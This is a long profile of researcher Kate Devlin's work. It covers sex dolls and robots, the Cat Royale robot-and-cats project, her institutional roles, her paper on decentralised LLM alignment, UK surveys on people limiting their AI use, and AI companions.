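*Harper's Magazine* praised Devlin's "calmer, more evidence-based middle path", in a line quoted by the bookseller Blue Cypress Books. The evidence matters most for her claim that there was no sign of harm among people who own sex dolls, which she based largely on owners' own accounts. She told *New Humanist* that many owners had made friends through owners' forums.

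*A methodological reckoning* explains that researchers usually either survey the general public, which includes very few owners, or recruit from doll forums, which gives them small and biased samples. It lists a 2020 study by Devlin and Chloé Locatelli among those that looked only at heterosexual men. The bias from forums could be large. For example, if ten of 100 owners used their dolls to act out violence, and one of those ten joined a forum along with half of the other 90, a researcher there would meet one violent owner and 45 respectful ones. The violent share would look like about 2% when it was really 10%. These numbers are invented, but nobody had the random sample needed to get real ones. Interviews also cannot show whether owning a doll changes how a man treats women.

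Devlin also drew a comparison with online pornography, which she said had grown enormously without a matching rise in sexual violence. This argument has the same weakness as Richardson's figures on prostitution, because sexual violence might have fallen further without the pornography. It would be better to follow doll owners over time, or to compare them with similar men who have no doll. A few researchers have since begun to compare owners with the general population, but until there are more such studies, the lack of evidence of harm is not very reassuring.

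Her forecast about the market has held up better. She expected sex robots to remain as niche as dolls, and told Interview that the things to watch were internet-connected sex toys and "AI companions that we can talk dirty to". Since then attention has moved from dolls to AI companions, chatbots and similar programs that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. The Digital Futures Institute at King's College London held an event on desire in February 2026, where the panel discussed dating apps, AI companions and online communities.

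### Trust, robots and three cats

From 2020 to 2024 Devlin was Advocacy and Engagement Director of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub (her staff page says "Trusted"). An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car or a care robot, that makes some decisions without a person directing each one. King's ran the hub with the universities of Southampton and Nottingham, using public money from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). According to the University of Southampton's *Centre for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, the hub coordinated a £33 million programme with six research groups, or nodes, elsewhere. The programme aimed to produce systems that were "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". A system can be one without the other, since people may distrust a safe machine or trust a dangerous one.

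In slides from March 2021, the TAS Hub (2021) reported funding of £11.7 million for itself and £3 million for each node, with more than 130 researchers across the programme. The nodes covered trust, resilience, functionality, verification, security, and governance and regulation. One of the programme's stated objectives was advocacy and engagement, Devlin's area, which meant giving regulators, policymakers, businesses and non-governmental organisations a single place in the UK to deal with researchers on these subjects.

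In 2022 the hub also engaged the artists' group Blast Theory, who made *Cat Royale*, an artwork in which a robot looked after cats. Devlin was one of fourteen people who wrote a short paper about it, along with the artists, computer scientists and specialists in animal behaviour. *TAS for Cats* (Schneiders, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2023) argued that because pets already live with automatic feeders, cat flaps and toys, people who design autonomous systems should treat them as stakeholders whose interests count in the design.

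Three cats called Clover, Pumpkin and Ghostbuster lived for twelve days in an enclosure built for them. A robot arm in the middle picked up toys from four magnetic racks and played with the cats. *Cat Royale* (2025), a later paper, describes how a program called a decision engine recommended games based on a continuing assessment of the cats' happiness. The cats played for up to six hours a day and had places to rest and hide, according to Somabotics' project page, *Cat Royale*. Animal welfare experts had helped plan the project at workshops in Nottingham.

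Daniel Mills, a professor of veterinary behavioural medicine and one of the paper's authors, wanted to know whether the human part of a cat's care matters to the cat. He reported in the University of Lincoln's *Are Cats and AI the Purrfect Partnership?* that the cats' relationships with their owners "did not weaken and if anything strengthened". The cats also seemed to grow closer to one another. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes, as Devlin does, that machines can add to company without displacing it. But there were only three cats, and the robot arrived together with a new home and hours of extra play, so nobody can tell which made the difference. The work was also meant to prompt debate, and Blast Theory turned it into an eight-hour film, which was touring in 2025, so that audiences could consider how far they would trust such a robot.

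### Power in AI and public roles

Devlin returned to gender in "Power in AI: Inequality Within and Without the Algorithm", a chapter published in November 2023 in *The Handbook of Gender, Communication, and Women's Human Rights*. The title refers to inequality both inside AI systems and in the world around them. She had been making related points in public for years. In the New Humanist interview she said that Silicon Valley's products were designed "by men, for men", citing the female voices of the early voice assistants and an Apple health tracker that launched without a way to record menstruation. She also thought this was bad business, since it left out half the market.

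In 2019 Devlin also became a non-executive director of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights and freedoms in the UK. Humanists UK made her a patron in July 2022 for her contribution to the public understanding of science, and since 2023 she has represented the organisation on the international AI, Faith and Civil Society Commission.

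## Professor and institute director, 2024 to 2026

King's made Devlin Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Society in 2024. It announced on 11 December that she would also become chair-director of the Digital Futures Institute (DFI), and she took over on 1 January 2025. Her predecessor, Marion Thain, had founded the institute in 2022 and was leaving to lead the Edinburgh Futures Institute.

The DFI post lets Devlin bring together researchers who would not normally work together. In King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin appointed Chair-Director of the Digital Futures Institute* (2024), she said that when policymakers, journalists and civil society came to King's with big questions, she wanted the answers to draw on the whole university. Much of this happens at public events. King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin* lists panels on security, quantum computing, diversity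 and women's sport, and a storytelling festival in June 2026 with 23 free events. Her inaugural lecture, "You Autocomplete Me", in June 2025, was about emotional encounters with technology.

She is also a co-investigator on Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), a publicly funded research programme on developing AI to benefit people and society, and leads its work at King's. King's gives the programme's budget as £31 million, while Devlin gives it as £32 million. RAi UK supported her 2025 paper on alignment and was a partner in her 2026 survey of public attitudes.

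Two other roles give her a way to reach governments. The AI, Faith and Civil Society Commission grew out of a meeting of 30 leaders shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. In a letter to the government, the commission's founders thanked the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life for their support, and Google for hosting. Devlin dates her appointment as Humanists UK's representative to 2023, while King's College London's *Commissioner, AI Faith & Civil Society Commission* gives 31 January 2024. The National (2023) was already quoting her in its December report on the commission, where she called AI "incredibly technocratic" and said that the global south and many parts of society had too little say in it.

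The commission can only try to persuade people. Devlin was a witness at a session that it helped to organise, recorded in the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence's *AI and Our Spiritual and Cultural Lives* (2024). The charity Humanists UK recommended the commission to the European Parliament as a model for regular consultation, according to its *Humanists helping to shape global AI regulations*.

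In 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) chose Devlin from nearly 1,200 applicants as one of 71 members of its new College of Experts. Members give up to five days a year to work ranging from short conversations to workshops and peer review, according to King's College London's *Professor Kate Devlin appointed to DSIT College of Experts* (2026). DSIT's recruitment advert describes the role as unpaid and typically lasting up to about 18 months, and lists scrutiny of a project's assumptions and financial models among the possible tasks. Members advise officials but do not make policy. Because they serve so few days, Devlin's influence will depend on which questions the department brings to her and how early.

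### Whose values a chatbot learns

Devlin's most detailed recent argument about AI concerns alignment, which means making a model behave in line with intended goals or values. In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) ask whose goals and values those are. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The lead author, Oriane Peter, also works in the Department of Digital Humanities.

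A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Whoever chooses the judges and writes their instructions shapes the answers everyone else gets. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged in 2022 that their model reflected their own preferences and those of the people they had hired, and that nobody could align a system to everyone's preferences at once. Peter and Devlin argue that the resulting models lean towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

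Peter and Devlin think this concentrates power in the companies that can afford to train large models. These companies decide what counts as "helpful" or "harmful", and so which views from the internet a model repeats and which it suppresses. Other firms build products on the same models, which spreads those decisions further. Peter and Devlin borrow the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea that power and knowledge reinforce each other. Powerful institutions shape what people accept as knowledge, and that knowledge makes their power seem normal.

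Peter and Devlin doubt that consulting more people is a sufficient remedy. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. The public's principles overlapped little with the company's own, yet Anthropic adopted only one of them in its next models. The company may have had good reasons to reject the rest, but Peter and Devlin object that the people it consulted had no say in that decision.

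Their alternative has three parts. Context means that developers should specify which people and which use they are aligning a model for, instead of appealing to "humans" in general. Participation means that those people have real influence over the model, which may include owning it or withdrawing from it. Pluralism means keeping disagreements visible.

A model can be pluralistic in several ways. Suppose 60% of people would give one reasonable answer to a question and 40% would give another. RLHF tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, so it could produce a model that gives the majority answer almost every time. A "distributional" model would give the first answer 60% of the time. An "Overton" model would give both answers in every reply, and a "steerable" model would give whichever answer fits the perspective someone has selected.

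Peter and Devlin work through two imaginary cases, chosen because they differ so much. One is a chatbot that tells voters about parties and elections. They worry that private companies, often American or Chinese, are taking over this job from democratic institutions. They would have a public body or trusted third party run the chatbot, using only approved sources. The narrowness of RLHF might even help here, because every voter should get consistent treatment. But the method is expensive, so perhaps only richer democracies could use it.

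The other case is a video game in which one model voices many characters. Studios often know little about the communities they portray, and both games and language models tend to reproduce stereotypes. Peter and Devlin suggest that each community could train the model to represent it and license the result to studios. The community could revoke the licence if a storyline was insulting. They cite how a Māori community has licensed data about itself.

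A technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) could make this affordable. Much of a language model consists of large grids of numbers. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid, for example, holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves the grid unchanged and learns a correction to it, which it builds by multiplying two thin grids, say 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together, the thin grids hold about 66,000 numbers, 0.4% as many as the full grid. A community could store and share them as a small file, and the studio would apply the correction whenever the relevant character spoke.

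| | Voter advice chatbot | Game characters |
|---|---|---|
| Who should gain power | Democratic institutions | The communities portrayed |
| Training method | RLHF, for consistency | LoRA, for variety and lower cost |
| Handling of disagreement | Each reply covers a range of views | Each character speaks from one perspective |
| Who decides | Parties, citizens and monitors, with a central authority if they cannot agree | Each community, separately |

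Because communities are not uniform, Peter and Devlin would let any subgroup split off and train its own version ("bankers for Bitcoin" is their example). They also warn studios against combining an "elderly" file with a "working class" one to create an elderly working-class character, because that would leave out the people the character was meant to represent.

Peter and Devlin accept that local control could weaken safety rules that ought to apply to everyone, since a community might allow its characters to incite violence. They reject the view that every moral belief is equally valid in its own setting, say that groups advocating violence should arguably get no platform, and suggest that studios may have to moderate what the characters say. They keep central oversight for the voter chatbot, because separate models for each party could create echo chambers. They also favour specialised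 systems on safety grounds, because nobody can define normal operating conditions for a model intended for every purpose, which makes its harms hard to measure.

This reply works better for the chatbot than for the game. If studios moderate the characters, companies are again deciding what counts as harmful, and Peter and Devlin wanted to take that power away from them. They also note that RLHF maintains safety rules across different uses more reliably than the simpler training they recommend to communities. It might be better for a regulator to set a short list of rules for everyone and leave the rest to local choice. Even these rules would be harder to enforce against dangers outside their two cases, such as help with a cyberattack, where a single permissive model could harm people who had no part in aligning it.

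Peter and Devlin did not build either system, and they call for tests of how much control communities would gain. Many groups lack the money or expertise to train even a small file. Communities would also be adjusting a model that someone else built, with whatever biases it already contained.

### How many people are pushing back

In 2026, Peter and Devlin studied people who would rather use less AI. *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with Jack Stilgoe of University College London and Dylan Orchard of King's, presents initial findings from a survey for the DFI and RAi UK. The polling company Deltapoll questioned 2,055 UK adults between 12 and 15 June 2026. The report also draws on a discussion at King's that February about friction, rejection and resistance.

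Of those surveyed, 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), the most common reason was concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for working the way they already did (22%). King's described the limits as "largely due to" privacy and security, which is a strong phrase for a reason that fewer than a third chose.

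"Pushback" may also overstate how much people were protesting. *The Imminent Burst*, an article in the King's student newspaper Roar News, reported that people commonly rejected AI because it didn't work as they wanted or because they lacked the skill to prompt it well, rather than as a political act. This is hard to reconcile with King's claim that people who choose not to use AI do not lack the skills. The report's summary concludes only that rejection "is not simply due to lack of skills".

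Gen Z, the youngest adults, used AI more regularly than millennials or baby boomers but were more likely to limit their use. More of them saw AI as a risk than as a benefit. One person quoted by Roar News used it every day but wished it "wasn't a thing".

Between October 2023 and June 2026, the share of adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% to 52%, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. If the earlier poll was about the same size, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 3 points, so the 4-point shift is probably real but small.

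The 42% is harder to interpret because it could include both people who refuse to use a chatbot and people who use one all day but never show it a bank statement. Deltapoll relied on people's own accounts of their habits, and people can't report AI use they haven't noticed, such as a program sorting their job application. Wording matters too, as GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns about surveys on this subject in general. When the ONS (2026), the UK's official statistics office, asked about AI's negative impacts, 77% mentioned the use of personal data without consent. Evidently, far more people worry about privacy than give it as their reason for using AI less.

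A few weeks earlier, in April, the polling company Opinium had surveyed 2,000 members of the public, plus extra samples of young people, students and employers, for a separate King's study, the Policy Institute's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Of the public, 48% said they would rather avoid technologies based on AI, but 43% expected to use it in future and 26% did not. Among university students, 77% used AI at least a few times a month, and 55% had deliberately done a task without it to keep up their own skills. That fits the later finding that many regular users also hold back.

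Elena Simperl, who directs the King's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, concluded in King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) that people were "asking us to do it better" rather than asking for AI to slow down. Bobby Duffy, director of the Policy Institute, took the same results to mean the public wanted to "move more carefully".

Duffy's reading fits the answers better. Asked to choose, 66% wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, and 13% wanted companies free to go as fast as possible. On jobs, 53% preferred protecting them even if that meant slower AI adoption and weaker growth, and 22% preferred encouraging businesses to adopt AI. Simperl is right that people did not ask for delay for its own sake, but they were willing to accept it in return for protection.

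Seventy per cent of people in Devlin's survey thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. She argued that they needed "meaningful ways to consent", including a choice about when AI is applied to them and a way to opt out where it matters, and that better products alone would not provide these.

### What she means by "doom"

She took this argument to a wider audience in October with *Down with AI doom*, an article for New Humanist (Devlin, 2026). She uses "doom" to mean the feeling that nobody can resist the spread of AI or the companies behind it, rather than human extinction, which the word often refers to in discussions of AI. The article does not assess whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so its title is not a judgment on people who fear one.

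Devlin argues against technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society then has to adapt. She objects that this idea makes change look inevitable when people with power have chosen it. She also argues that technology affects far more people than its users, including miners who dig up the raw materials, content moderators, and people who live near data centres. Individuals can ignore AI summaries or refuse to generate pointless images, but they have little control over software that their employer or phone maker has already installed.

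Her answer is collective action. "We have the numbers," she writes, pointing to copyright lawsuits, protests against data centres and tens of thousands of letters to MPs. She also puts some faith in consumer power. Her own survey suggests this is the weaker tool, because a boycott requires an alternative and most people did not think they could avoid AI. Lawsuits and political pressure don't require an alternative, but they do depend on law, so her remark that "there's no regulation" to stop the big companies is too sweeping.

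According to openDemocracy's *The Illusion of Neutral Technology* (2026), she argued in a podcast interview the next month that the most urgent threats were the environmental impact of data centres and the exploitation of workers in the AI supply chain, not superintelligent robots. These harms are already happening. That is a good reason to act on them now, but little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is or how long people would have to prevent one. The two concerns don't have to compete, since someone worried about either could want more public control over AI companies.

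In the interview, she also returned to themes from the alignment paper. She criticised executives who call their platforms neutral tools after building particular values into them, and warned that a few similar models were flattening human knowledge and erasing marginalised voices. The programme's summary mentions the "cynical optics" of AI companies lobbying the Vatican. This was an awkward subject for her as a member of a commission that began at a meeting hosted by Google and supported by the Vatican.

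### AI companions

When Devlin opposed a ban on sex robots in 2015, few people had a machine they could confide in. In the openDemocracy interview, she discussed the millions who have since become deeply attached to chatbots, some of which play the part of a boyfriend. Part of the appeal is that the chatbot does not judge them. The programme's central question was whether people were losing their connection to other humans or finding new ways to cope, and Devlin's earlier work gives reasons to take both possibilities seriously.

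She is also one of 62 co-authors of *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025), which offers a way to think about such relationships. The paper starts from the fact that people expect different things from a friend, a boss and a shop assistant, and sorts those expectations by four functions a relationship can have: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. The underlying theory comes from earlier work by Brian Earp and others on relationships between humans, so the paper's thesis is not Devlin's own.

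Their opening example is a lonely, depressed user whose chatbot refuses to discuss personal matters and suggests looking for help elsewhere. That might be a sensible boundary for a maths tutor, but it would look like a serious fault in an app that screens people for mental health problems. A designer therefore cannot judge the reply without knowing the chatbot's intended role.

Copying the rules from human relationships would not be enough, because AI, unlike a human partner, probably has no conscious experience and never gets tired. An AI companion available at three in the morning could help someone through a bad night, but it could also lead them to expect the same of a spouse. Earp and colleagues accept that AI can offer more consistent support than people can, but they warn of unhealthy dependence and of expectations that spill over into human relationships. Kathleen Richardson had feared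 a similar spillover from sex robots.

They also describe these relationships as "layered", because the company that provides the AI stands between the user and the chatbot. The user may experience care while the company is selling a subscription, and the company can change the companion's personality or shut it down. Devlin's arguments about power and consent apply most directly to companions here, because someone who chose to start talking to a chatbot may have no say in how it changes.

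Devlin told openDemocracy that she no longer believes in the absolute objectivity of the scientific method, because controlled laboratory experiments miss the messy ways people use technology. An hour with a chatbot in a laboratory can't show how a year of using one affects a marriage. But lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot companion, so researchers who only observe users in daily life will struggle to tell whether the chatbot made them lonelier. To get better evidence, they would need to follow people over time and compare them with similar non-users, as with doll owners.
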